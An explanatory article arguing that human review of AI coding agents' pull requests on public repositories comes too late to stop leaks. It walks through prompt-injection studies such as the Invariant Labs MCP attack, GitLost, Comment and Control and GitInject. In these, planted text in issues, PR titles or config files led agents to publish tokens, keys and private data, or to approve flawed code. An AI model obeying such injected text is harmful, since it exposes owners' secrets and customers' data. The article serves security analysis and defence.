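# Why human review of agent pull requests does not prevent leakage

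## How a coding agent proposes changes to a public repository

A coding agent is an AI system that works on software on its own. It reads the code, runs tools such as tests, writes changes and posts them for people to consider. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Much of their work happens on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where developers store and discuss code, much of it public. Agents are now routine there. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, more than one in five code reviews on the site involved an agent in 2026. That count includes reviews done by agents.

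An agent that works in public can publish something it should not, such as a password, a customer's name or some of a company's private code. A leak occurs when private material becomes readable by people who are not entitled to it, even if no one can show that an outsider read it. The usual safeguard is to have a person review the agent's change before it becomes part of the project.

### The objects and who can touch them

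GitHub compares a repository to a project folder that also keeps the history of every file. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files. A branch is a parallel version of the project that can receive commits without changing the main version. To push is to send commits to the copy of the repository on GitHub. A fork is a separate repository that starts as a copy of another and stays connected to it. An issue is a discussion thread about a bug, a task or a question, and a comment is a post in such a thread or on a proposed change.

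Merging applies the changes on one branch to another, usually the main one. A pull request is a proposal to merge, with a description, a list of changes and a discussion. Merge review is the human check that decides whether the merge happens. A draft pull request is marked as unfinished, and nobody can merge it yet, but it is as visible as any other pull request. GitHub's *Pull requests* recommends drafts to people who want to share work in progress.

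According to GitHub's *About repositories*, everyone on the internet can read a public repository, while a private one is accessible only to its owner, people the owner has given access and certain members of the owning organisation. GitHub's *Forks* states that a fork of a public repository is also public and that its owner cannot change that setting alone, so moving the work into a fork does not make it private.

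The access needed to write to a public repository depends on the action. The table follows GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* and the rule that every GitHub user has read access to every public repository.

| Action | Public repository | Private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Open an issue or comment | Any GitHub user | Anyone with read access |
| Make a fork | Any GitHub user | Anyone with read access, if the owner allows forks |
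| Open a pull request from a fork | Any GitHub user | Anyone with read access who has a fork |
| Push commits or a new branch | People with write access | People with write access |
| Merge a pull request | People with write access | People with write access |

Strangers can therefore add text to a public project, but they cannot change its code. An agent working on the project reads some of that text, and strangers can read what it writes.

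### One task from issue to merge

Suppose a public repository holds a library for reading spreadsheets, and a user finds that the library crashes on an empty file. She opens an issue, which requires only an account. A maintainer, who looks after the project and has write access, reads the issue and assigns it to Copilot.

According to GitHub's documentation, the agent then receives the issue's title and description, the comments posted so far, and any extra instructions the maintainer typed. It does not receive later comments. GitHub also withholds comments from people without write access, but the agent still receives the description, which was written by a stranger in this case.

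The agent now works in a temporary development environment, for at most 59 minutes per session. It looks through the files, finds the line that assumes at least one row, changes it and runs the tests. It pushes its commits to a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/", the only branch it can write to. It opens a draft pull request and asks the maintainer for a review when it has finished.

The maintainer reads the changes and notices that a file with only a header row would still cause a crash. He writes a comment that mentions @copilot. An eyes emoji appears on the comment, a new session begins, and by default the agent pushes its new commits to the same branch. Some agents can also reply to reviewers' comments in writing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can do this from the user's own GitHub account, with a label that marks the reply as the agent's.

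The project's automated workflows, which build and test the code on GitHub's machines, do not run on the agent's changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub requires this approval because workflows can hold secrets that a malicious change could misuse. The changes are already on GitHub before anyone clicks the button, so it only controls whether the code runs.

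Finally, a person merges or closes the pull request, under fairly strict review rules. Copilot cannot approve or merge it, or mark its own draft as ready. The maintainer who asked for the change cannot approve it either, so a project that requires an approval needs a second person to give it.

Other agents follow a somewhat different order. Anthropic describes a cloud version of Claude Code that copies the repository to a virtual machine, does the work and pushes a branch to GitHub before the user reviews the changes and creates a pull request. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex stops earlier and shows the user its answer and a list of its changes. The user then chooses whether to open a pull request.

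The order matters because of public writes, which are actions that put text, code or files where people outside the organisation can read them. In the spreadsheet example, the agent's first public write is the push to its branch, which happens before anyone has looked at the content. The same is true of Claude Code on a public repository, but a Codex user can look at the content first.

### Where agents run and what they can read

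An agent that could read only a public repository would have nothing private to leak. The private material comes from whatever else the agent can read, which depends mostly on where it runs.

A coding agent running on a developer's machine shares it with the developer's own files. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access and can change files only in the current workspace. But it can read the files there without asking, and a working folder often holds material the project doesn't publish, such as credentials. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code uploads a local repository to the cloud from a Mac or Linux computer, it leaves out uncommitted edits to files that look like credentials, including the ".env" files where developers keep passwords and the key files that unlock remote servers. On native Windows, it uploads uncommitted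 edits to any file the project already tracks, whatever the file's name.

The developer's accounts also give the agent access to more data. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that a manipulated chat in the VS Code editor can expose GitHub tokens (strings that work like passwords) and confidential files. Some developers connect their agent to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's MCP server can access the user's private repositories as well as the public ones, and can open pull requests.

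When the agent runs in **a vendor's cloud**, it gets a fresh machine without the developer's unrelated files. Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials outside that machine, and OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts. But OpenAI leaves ordinary environment variables, the settings that programs read when they run, in place for the whole task, so the agent can read a password that a team has stored as a variable rather than a secret. A single Claude Code session can also work across several repositories. If the developer connected GitHub with a token from the command line, the session can reach every repository that token gives access to, including private ones.

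Copilot cloud agent runs as an automated workflow on GitHub Actions, the service that also runs projects' tests. By default it can read only the repository it is working in, and GitHub withholds the organisation's workflow secrets unless someone adds them to the agent's own environment. Teams can give it more to read by connecting it to Slack, Microsoft Teams, Jira or Linear, where it can read the conversation in which someone mentions it. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, these integrations can only create a pull request directly, not work on a branch first, so a mention in a private chat can lead straight to a pull request. A maintainer can also assign an issue from a private repository to an agent working in a public one, though GitHub shows a warning.

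Teams can also schedule the agent or have it start whenever someone opens an issue, so a person doesn't have to start each run. Some build their own workflows, in which a script copies the text of an issue or pull request into a model's instructions and runs with the repository's token. GitHub tells reviewers to block such a workflow if the agent's step can read secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which introduces the company's own system for building agent workflows, raises a similar concern about agents that can access both a repository and the internet.

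### Prompt injection and accidents

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. In the spreadsheet example, the user could have ended her bug report by asking that the pull request include the contents of the local configuration file, "to help with debugging". The maintainer might skim past this request, and the agent might follow it.

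*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why this works. A language model receives its owner's instructions, the bug report and the files as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and it cannot reliably give less weight to the text that came from a stranger. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to say something its maker forbids. A jailbreak may only embarrass the vendor, but prompt injection can let an attacker steal the user's data.

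Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data
- it reads text that an attacker could have written
- it has some way to send data out

He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once. He does not trust filters to make the combination safe. He says that catching 95% of attacks, as vendors may advertise, is a failing grade in web security.

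An agent working on a public repository largely meets two of the conditions by default, because anyone can write an issue and the agent posts code and text that anyone can read. GitHub strips out hidden characters and ignores comments from people without write access, which helps, but a visible instruction in the issue's description still reaches the agent. Vendors also restrict internet access. Copilot works behind a firewall, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the reasons for keeping Codex offline by default. These limits make it harder to send data to an attacker's server, but they cannot block the branch or the pull request without also blocking the work, and Willison counts a pull request among the ways to carry data out. The main condition the team can still control is the agent's access to private data.

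An agent can also leak private data without an attacker. GitHub says Copilot could give away sensitive information "either accidentally or due to malicious user input". An accidental leak requires only access to private data and a way to make it public. To show that its fix works, an agent might paste a test log containing an access token into the pull request's description. Or it might explain a change by summarising the chat that led to it, including the name of the customer who complained. Copilot scans the code it writes for known types of secrets, but the description isn't part of that code, and a customer's name isn't a known type of secret.

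GitHub's general rule for its agents is that they must not start any irreversible change without a human involved. GitHub gives the example that Copilot can only create pull requests and cannot commit directly to the default branch. This helps protect the code, since a team can reject a bad change. But on a public repository, outsiders can read an agent's branches, pull requests and comments as soon as the agent posts them. Merge review decides only whether the change enters the main branch, so it cannot prevent a leak through those posts, and at best the reviewer discovers one that has already happened.

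## What becomes public before anyone reviews it

An agent's work reaches GitHub in pieces, and outsiders can read some pieces earlier than others. The table below covers a public repository and an agent that posts on its own, as Copilot does. For each kind of output, it lists when outsiders can first read it, whom GitHub notifies, and any human check GitHub requires before it becomes public.

According to GitHub's *About notifications*, anyone with access to a repository can watch it. Any GitHub user can therefore watch a public repository. GitHub also subscribes people to a thread when they comment or when someone mentions or assigns them. In the table, "subscribers" means all of these people. Code owners are people a project has named as responsible for particular files.

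| Output | When outsiders can first read it | Whom GitHub notifies | Human check required before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch push | When GitHub receives the push | Subscribers to the pull request, if one is open; otherwise any address the project has set up for push emails | None |
| Commit message | With the push | The same people as for the push | None |
| Draft pull request | When the agent opens it | Subscribers | None |
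| Ordinary pull request | When the agent opens it | Subscribers, plus code owners, whom GitHub asks for a review | None |
| Pull request description | With the pull request | The same people as for the pull request | None |
| Issue comment | When the agent posts it | Subscribers, including anyone the comment mentions | None |
| Review comment | When the agent submits it | Subscribers, including anyone the comment mentions | None |
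| Attachment | When the agent attaches the file, which can be before it posts the comment | Nobody for the upload itself; subscribers for the comment | None |
| Workflow log | When the workflow runs | People who follow workflow activity | By default, a person approves running workflows on Copilot's changes |

Approving workflow runs is the only check in the table, and it does little to prevent a leak. According to GitHub's *Viewing workflow run history*, anyone with read access can view the logs, so on a public repository outsiders can see whatever a test prints. The log does not exist until the run has been approved, so the approver cannot check it for a customer's name beforehand.

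GitHub does not automatically ask code owners to review a draft pull request. A team that has its agent open drafts as a precaution may therefore delay review by the people most likely to notice a leak, while outsiders can read the draft from the start.

According to GitHub's *Attaching files*, a comment can include log files, crash dumps, spreadsheets and zip archives of up to 25 MB each. GitHub uploads a file as soon as someone attaches it, and on a public repository anyone with the file's address can open it without logging in. The early upload matters less than the size, because outsiders would normally get the address from the comment, and few reviewers will read a 25 MB log to the end.

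A push also publishes every new commit on the branch, including the ones the agent later corrected. Suppose an agent commits a configuration file containing a password, notices the mistake and deletes the file in its next commit. When it pushes the branch, both commits go to GitHub. Reviewers usually work from the "Files changed" tab, which shows the overall difference between the branch and the main version. The deleted file does not appear there, so a reviewer could read every line and approve the change without seeing the password.

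If the agent pushes to a fork instead, outsiders can reach anything in it without finding the fork. They can go through the original repository or any of its other forks, because all of them share the same Git data.

### GitLab and Gerrit

GitLab, a competing site, calls its pull requests merge requests. According to GitLab's *Project and group visibility*, anyone can copy a public project there, even without an account. GitLab differs most in how it handles comments. *Comments and threads* describes internal notes, which only project members with at least the "Reporter" role can read, even on a public issue or merge request. Replies to an internal note are also internal, and nobody can turn the note into an ordinary comment later. If an agent wrote all its explanations as internal notes, outsiders couldn't read them, but they could still read the code it pushed. Teams can also make a whole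 issue or merge request confidential.

Gerrit is a code server that teams can use to review every commit before it enters the main code. According to Gerrit's *User Guide*, an uploaded commit waits in a "staging area" until reviewers approve it. While it waits, people with read access can fetch it with an ordinary Git command. Gerrit also emails people who watch the project when someone uploads a change. Marking the change as work in progress stops most notifications to reviewers, but the change remains "visible to anyone".

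Gerrit offers private changes, which only the owner, the reviewers and people with a special permission can see, but they are easy to expose by accident. If a developer uploads an ordinary change on top of a private one, people who can see the new change can also see the private commit beneath it. Someone who finds the commit's identifier in a build log can fetch the code directly if they would have had access to it without the private setting.

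### Publication, first copy, review and merge

Four moments matter when an agent posts private material to a public repository:

- publication, when outsiders can first read the material
- the first outside copy, when someone outside the organisation holds a version that the organisation cannot delete
- review, when a person checks the change
- merge, when the change enters the main branch

An agent's pull request becomes public before anyone reviews it, and outsiders can copy it at any time after that. Only a check completed before publication can prevent a leak, so merge review cannot prevent one, however careful the reviewer is.

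Suppose Copilot is working on the spreadsheet bug and at 10:12 pushes a commit that includes a test log containing an access token. It finishes at 10:40 and asks the maintainer for a review. He opens the pull request at 13:00, sees the token and closes the pull request without merging. The main branch never contained the token, but outsiders could read it for almost three hours before he saw it, and they still can because closing a pull request does not delete its branch.

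Faster review would shorten the gap between publication and review but couldn't eliminate it, because the reviewer only sees material that is already public. Speed still helps, since a leaked token may do no harm if the reviewer revokes it before anyone copies it.

The first copy outside GitHub can be a notification email, sent almost as soon as the content is published and without anyone visiting the page. GitHub's *Configuring notifications* states that notification emails contain the original content in both formatted and plain text. Recipients can keep these emails for as long as they have storage, and deleting a comment on GitHub does not delete the emails. A single account can watch up to 10,000 repositories.

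Several rounds of review do not prevent leakage either, because each correction Copilot pushes is public before the maintainer reads it. GitHub recommends sending review comments in batches rather than one at a time, which should also reduce the number of unreviewed pushes.

### Why the same review protects the main branch

In security, integrity means that nobody can make unauthorised changes to something, and confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it. Merge review protects the integrity of the main branch well because the reviewer can refuse a bad change before it is merged. Most of the harm from a bad change begins at the merge, when other developers start to build on it and users start to receive it.

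In Gerrit, developers often upload several versions of a change, and only the version that reviewers approve enters the target branch. People can still fetch the rejected versions from the staging area. If one contains a password, rejecting it keeps that version out of the code but doesn't stop people from reading the password.

Mistakes in the main branch are also easier to repair than leaks. A developer can undo a bad merge with another commit, although the bad version may already have harmed users who installed it in the meantime. Once an outsider has read a customer's name, a later commit can't undo the disclosure.

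Approval of workflow runs works, as merge review does, because a person decides before the harmful event, which in this case is the run.

### How GitHub describes the risks of its own agent

In the April 2026 version of its published risks for Copilot cloud agent, GitHub lists pushing code and leaking information separately, with measures against each. It places human review before merging under the risk that the agent "can push code changes to your repository", along with limits on who can start the agent, which branch it can write to and what its credentials allow. For instance, the agent cannot run Git commands such as "git push" directly and can perform only simple push operations.

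A separate entry covers the risk that the agent could leak code or other sensitive information. The only measure GitHub lists there is restricting the agent's internet access, and it does not mention human review.

This supports the ordering argument, since the company that designed the workflow does not list merge review as a protection against leaks. But the list is only short documentation, and some measures in other entries also help prevent leaks. For example, filtering hidden text out of issues makes some prompt injections harder. The limits on branches and credentials help less, because they control where the agent can write rather than who can read the result.

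The internet restriction does not cover writes to GitHub. In its firewall documentation from August 2026, GitHub says the firewall "always allows access" to the hosts Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. An attacker could therefore still collect a token from a commit on the agent's branch.

GitHub also acknowledges gaps in the firewall that restricts the agent's access to other servers. The firewall applies only to programs the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to MCP servers or the setup steps a team has configured. Sophisticated attacks may get around it, and GitHub advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution. Administrators can add permitted addresses or turn the firewall off.

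The firewall may itself create a small leak. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Outsiders can read that warning on a public repository. If an injected instruction led the agent to write a password directly into the command, the warning could publish the password even though the firewall blocked the request. GitHub's firewall documentation does not mention removing secrets from these warnings.

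Copilot scans the code it writes for secrets, and GitHub lists this scan among its measures against vulnerable code. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, the agent tries to fix any problem the scan finds before it finishes the pull request. That can be well after the first push. A scan that finds a password at the end of a session helps the reviewer, but it comes too late to prevent the leak if the agent pushed the password half an hour earlier. Administrators can also disable the scan.

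### Private repositories

The ordering argument applies only if outsiders can read what the agent posts. A push to a private repository reveals nothing to the public. If the team later copies selected changes to a public repository, a reviewer can check them before outsiders see them.

An agent can still leak material to people inside the organisation. Suppose a contractor has access to one private repository, and the agent working there can also read the company's customer-support chats. If the agent quotes a chat in a pull request, the contractor can read something he was not entitled to see. More people can see the quote if the pull request is in what GitHub calls an internal repository, which every member of the company's enterprise account can read. Notification emails can spread the material further, because members can have them sent to personal addresses unless the organisation restricts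 this.

A private repository may also become public later. According to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*, everyone can then see the code and the history and logs of its workflows. If the project used shared workflows, those logs can include the names of other repositories in the organisation. An agent may have worked there for years while reviewers checked only whether its changes were correct. Making the repository public exposes all of this at once, so someone would have to check the old branches and logs as well as the current code.

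Making a repository private again does not reverse this, because existing public forks stay public. GitHub also detaches those forks from the original, so the organisation has even less connection to the copies it wants to remove.

### Agents with nothing private to read

Pushing before review also matters much less if the agent starts on a fresh machine with only the public repository, no stored passwords and no connection to the company's other tools. It can then push early without revealing a customer's name. This is the strongest exception because it works even if the agent follows every malicious instruction it reads.

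A team can limit an agent to information that everyone who can read the repository may also read, but this limit is hard to maintain. Somebody may later connect the agent to a chat service or add a password to its environment to make a test pass. The person who gives the agent a task can also include private details in the instructions. The team would need to recheck what the agent can read after each such change.

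The agent can also produce sensitive information from public material. Suppose an agent working only on public code finds a flaw that lets attackers take over any server running the software. If it pushes a fix with a commit message that explains the flaw, attackers can learn about it before users can install a corrected version. Gerrit recommends developing security fixes in a copy of the repository with very restricted access, and moving them to the public repository only after a corrected release is out. An agent looking for bugs in public code needs a similar arrangement, even if it has no access to secrets.

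### Blocking secrets at push time

GitHub runs one check, called push protection, that scans for passwords, tokens and similar secrets before accepting new material. If the scan detects a secret, GitHub refuses the push, so the secret never becomes public. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, this is on by default for users who push to public repositories, and it covers command-line pushes as well as edits and file uploads on the website.

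Whether push protection covers other text depends on how the agent posts it. Programs often control GitHub through its REST API. GitHub's *Working with push protection from the REST API* names two operations that include the block, and both write file contents, not comments or pull request descriptions. Protection is broader through GitHub's MCP server, where GitHub blocks secrets in any action the agent takes on a public repository, such as creating an issue. An agent using the REST API might therefore publish a token that GitHub would have blocked through the MCP server.

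GitHub (2025) presented the MCP scan partly as a defence against prompt injection, since planted text can trick agents into pasting credentials into their requests. The company also warned that the scan would not stop "non-secret data leaks" or leaks through channels it does not scan. A paragraph about an unannounced product has no recognisable format, and neither does most private source code. Organisations that turn on push protection can define extra patterns, which might catch customer numbers in a fixed format, but they cannot write a pattern for all their confidential information.

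The scan misses some real secrets too. GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* explains that push protection blocks only the most identifiable types, to avoid false alarms, and may miss older versions of some tokens. Some credentials, such as Amazon's cloud keys, come in two parts, and GitHub detects them only if both parts are in the same file. GitHub does not scan pushes larger than 50 MB to public repositories, and a scan of a very large push can run out of time. Agents mostly make small changes, so the limits on type probably matter more for them than those on size.

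Users can also override the block. When a repository has its own push protection, anyone with write access can bypass it by default after choosing a reason, such as "It's used in tests". GitHub then records the bypass and alerts the administrators, but it generates no alert when only the user's personal push protection applies. Programs can request a bypass through the REST API, so an agent with a developer's credentials might be able to bypass the block without asking the developer. It might do so because it has mistaken a working token for test data.

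Organisations can prevent this by requiring designated people to approve each bypass. A person then decides before publication, which is necessary to prevent a leak. But that person only sees pushes in which the scan has found a secret, and all other pushes go through without a human check.

GitLab has a similar block that runs before its server accepts a push. According to GitLab's *Secret push protection*, only Ultimate, the most expensive plan, includes it, so a volunteer project on the free plan does not get it.

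When a secret does get through, GitHub may still find it afterwards, because it scans issues, pull requests and their comments and alerts the repository's administrators, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning*. It also reports some types of secret to the companies that issued them, which can then cancel them. GitHub (2024) announced in August 2024 that it had found more than 100,000 unique secrets outside code since January. People probably posted most of them, since coding agents were still rare, but agents now write in the same places. A company can cancel and replace a leaked token within minutes, but it cannot do this for a customer's name or its private source code, which the scan is also least likely to find.

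## Experiments in which agents leaked private data without a merge

Since May 2025, several groups of researchers have made agents leak private data without anyone merging anything, as we would expect if merge review comes too late to prevent a leak. They mostly did this in repositories they set up for the purpose.

### Private data in an unmerged pull request

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, which makes security tools for agents, published an attack on agents that use GitHub's MCP server. Their test account owned a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue in the public repository. The agent, Claude 4 Opus running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop, could also read the private ones.

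The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the Pacman repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at the project's open issues. Claude found the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read as soon as it was opened, named some of the private projects and gave the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

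The user could have stopped the agent before it posted anything, because Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, including the one that opens a pull request. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The researchers blame the way such agents combine their tools, not the code of GitHub's server, so they do not think GitHub can fix the problem with a patch. Willison noted that this one server meets all three of his conditions for data theft. The experiment shows that the leak is possible, but the researchers give no success rate. Their company also sells the kind of product they recommend as a remedy.

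### A private file in a public comment

The Invariant attack began when a person asked the agent to do something, whereas in the GitLost attack the agent started automatically. *GitLost* (Sasi Levi, 2026) describes how Levi's company, Noma Security, tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system in which teams describe automated agent tasks in ordinary language. Assigning an issue to someone started the workflow, in which the agent read the issue's title and description and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

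Noma opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting. One question in it was about the README, or introductory file, of a private repository. The agent answered in a public comment that included the file's contents.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the agent's reply, which shows that the leaked README was harmless and consisted of a title and a few words of description. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories. The model refused the request when Noma made it alone, but complied when Noma reworded it slightly to look like part of a task already under way. GitHub's automated safeguards did not stop the agent's comment, and no person had to approve it.

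The published accounts disagree about who assigned the issue. This matters because strangers can open an issue in a public repository but normally cannot assign it. Levi writes that "a GitHub automation" assigned it, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) repeats this. But mcp.directory, a small site that looked through Noma's public test repository, says the researchers assigned it themselves.

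If an automation assigned the issue, a stranger could have caused the leak without anyone in the organisation taking part. If the researchers assigned it, they stood in for a maintainer, and a real maintainer might have noticed the odd question. That maintainer would have checked only the issue, though, and the agent would still have posted its comment without anyone reading it first.

Several developers who commented on the test issue, quoted by mcp.directory, objected that Noma had created the problem itself. It had made an access token, given it access to private repositories and handed it to an agent that answers strangers. GitHub's documentation already advised teams to give agents access to as few repositories as possible. The objection is fair about blame, and it also limits what the test shows about ordinary projects, since Noma did not measure how many have a similar token. But in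 a project that does have one, reviewing pull requests would not have helped, because the data leaked through a comment.

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from the technology site The Register and had not added a warning that Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast found no public statement or security advisory, but reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable set-up. Both reports could be right if GitHub made the update after The Next Web's article. Neither mentions a fix to the code.

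### Limiting an agent to one repository

Both attacks needed an agent that could read a private repository and write to a public one. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner propose limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model blocks any tool call that names a different repository or owner than an earlier call did. A planted instruction could still cause the model to attempt such a call, but the call would fail.

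The rule would have stopped both leaks, but it would also stop some useful work, such as fixing a public library after looking at how a private program uses it. A team can get much the same protection by giving the agent a token that works for a single repository. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner consider such tokens too rigid for many tasks, although their own example rule is hardly more flexible within a session.

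*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a finer rule. The system attaches secrecy labels to the agent and to each place it might write to. The agent may write only to a place whose label includes every secrecy tag the agent carries. An agent that has read files in a private repository carries that repository's tag, so it can write to that repository but not to a public one without the tag. In the library example, the agent could read both repositories and change the private program, but could not then post a fix to the public library.

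InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma considers agents with access to several repositories especially valuable targets and recommends limiting what agents can post publicly. Limiting repository access alone does not protect private data from other sources, because an agent working in a single public repository may still hold a password or the API key for its model.

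### Credentials in comments and commits

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on these credentials under the name "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attacks worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three ran as automated GitHub Actions workflows that held API keys and access tokens. The agents read pull request titles, issue descriptions and comments that outsiders could write.

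OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a test in which Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's agent posted its own API key as a comment. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, secrets could also appear in issue comments and commits. The attacker needed no outside server because GitHub carried both the instruction and the stolen key, so a firewall like Copilot's would leave this route open.

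According to OODA Loop, GitHub Actions normally withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, which is how strangers usually submit code. An attacker who uses a pull request therefore needs a project that has chosen a less restrictive setting. This protection does not cover issues and comments, because they do not come from forks.

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for workflows with the same weakness across GitHub. They built a tool that first checks whether an outsider's text can reach the agent. It then runs the workflow to see where the text ends up in the model's instructions and what the agent can do. Finally, it writes an attack for that workflow and revises it until the attack works or the tool stops. They report 4,174 workflows that an attacker could hijack. These relied on 15 widely used GitHub Actions, which are reusable components,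 including the official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

That count is larger than the number of workflows that could leak private data, because it also includes attacks that change data or send requests to a connected service. The researchers counted vulnerable workflows, whether or not attackers had exploited them. Some may now be safe, because several of the affected companies fixed the problems after the researchers reported them. Google, for example, fixed a workflow where the attack had worked even though the workflow labelled the outsider's text as untrusted and allowed the agent only a short list of commands.

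Any outsider could start the agent in some of the workflows, while in others a maintainer had to start it after seeing the outsider's text. Fendley and colleagues consider two ways an attacker can get around that check: hiding instructions where the model will read them but the maintainer is unlikely to see them, or changing the text after the maintainer has looked. Even a careful maintainer would be checking the agent's input, before the agent has written any output that could leak data.

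### Eleven attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments. The researchers tested agents from four providers: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Cline, a coding agent that ran on OpenAI models. The agents reviewed pull requests or answered issues. For each run, the researchers' program created a new public repository, installed a real workflow and submitted the attack. It then waited for the agent to finish, checked the result on GitHub and deleted the repository.

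The attacker could do only what an outsider can do on a public project, such as open a pull request from a fork or write in an issue. The agent could read the pull request or issue, the repository and, depending on the workflow, a GitHub token or the key for its model. No person approved the run or read the agent's comment before it was posted. The researchers left out human approval because they wanted to study fully automatic review.

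The researchers ran the attacks on GitHub itself because whether an attack works can depend on small details of the machine. To check how much these details matter, they compared their results with three simulated tests of agent security. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the simulations, missed ten of the 14, and the other two missed all of them. In several of these attacks, the agent looked for a credential that existed on GitHub's machine but not in the simulation.

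In live testing, the researchers also ruled out an attack that tricked Claude into attaching a project's release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but when they submitted the same pull request from a fork, GitHub never started the workflow.

The remaining eleven attacks had different aims, and only some of them leaked anything. The next table counts each pairing of an attack with a workflow. An attack "worked" if it succeeded with at least one of the models tested.

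| Aim of the attack | Pairings tried | Worked | Leak of private data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a token or key | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Make the agent overlook a flaw in the code | 6 | 5 | No |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 | No |

Data theft worked in 6 of 13 pairings, while attacks on judgement or cost worked in 9 of 10. The paper's headline total of 15 out of 23 combines the two, which makes leaks look more likely than they were in these tests.

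The leaks did not require anyone to merge anything. In the thefts that the paper describes in detail, the agent posted the token or key in its comment on the pull request. Cline, which anyone could start by mentioning it in a comment, listed the private repositories in a public reply to an issue.

#### Instructions from an unmerged file

The attacks worked best when the outsider put instructions in a configuration file. Coding agents often read a project's rules, such as how to run its tests, from a file like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A workflow that reviews a pull request usually copies the proposed version of the project onto its machine, including any configuration file the outsider added. The agent then loads that file as if the project's owner had written it.

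Isbarov and colleagues tested how much the configuration file mattered by putting the same request either there or in the pull request's description. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the request worked in the file but failed in the description. For instance, each of the three Gemini models leaked the API key in all five runs when the request was in the file and in none when it was in the description.

Maintainers normally decide at the merge whether to adopt new project rules. Here the agent followed the rules while the pull request was still waiting for review, and could publish a credential before the maintainers had decided.

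The Gemini key theft depended on a change the researchers made to Google's example workflow. The original workflow uses a setting under which GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from forks. The researchers replaced it with one that makes the secrets available, which Google documents with a security warning. The other GitHub workflows kept their published settings, and the theft of GitHub tokens did not depend on the change.

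The result held across different wordings. The researchers tested ten variations each of a token theft and an attack on the agent's judgement against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked from the configuration file and none worked from the description. Both attacks also worked from a configuration file in five of five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, the token theft also worked from the description, so the outcome can depend on the platform.

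#### Attacks on judgement and cost

In the attacks on judgement, an outsider proposed code with a security flaw and tried to make the agent overlook it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the flaw in a normal run. When the pull request also contained a configuration file with instructions for reviewers to ignore that kind of problem, the model approved the flawed code and raised only minor issues.

This harms the project's integrity, so merge review can still help. A person who reads the code before merging may notice the flaw, although an approving comment from the agent could make that less likely. If the agent posts an API key in a comment, however, the key is already public by the time a person notices it.

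The attack meant to raise the owner's costs used a pull request with a very long description to make the agent process and write a large amount of text. The researchers calculated that one such pull request would cost the owner $1.11 if the agent complied and $0.32 even if it refused. Only a check before the agent starts can prevent this charge, because the owner has already incurred it by the time a reviewer sees the result.

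### What the defences stopped

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four steal credentials, four target the agent's judgement and one targets cost. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or outdated documentation, to see how much each defence reduced the agents' usefulness. The table lists the attacks that still worked, grouped by aim.

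| Defence | Useful tasks completed (of 5) | Data theft (of 4) | Judgement (of 4) | Cost (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove the agent's power to merge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Do not store GitHub's token on disk | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent runs | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
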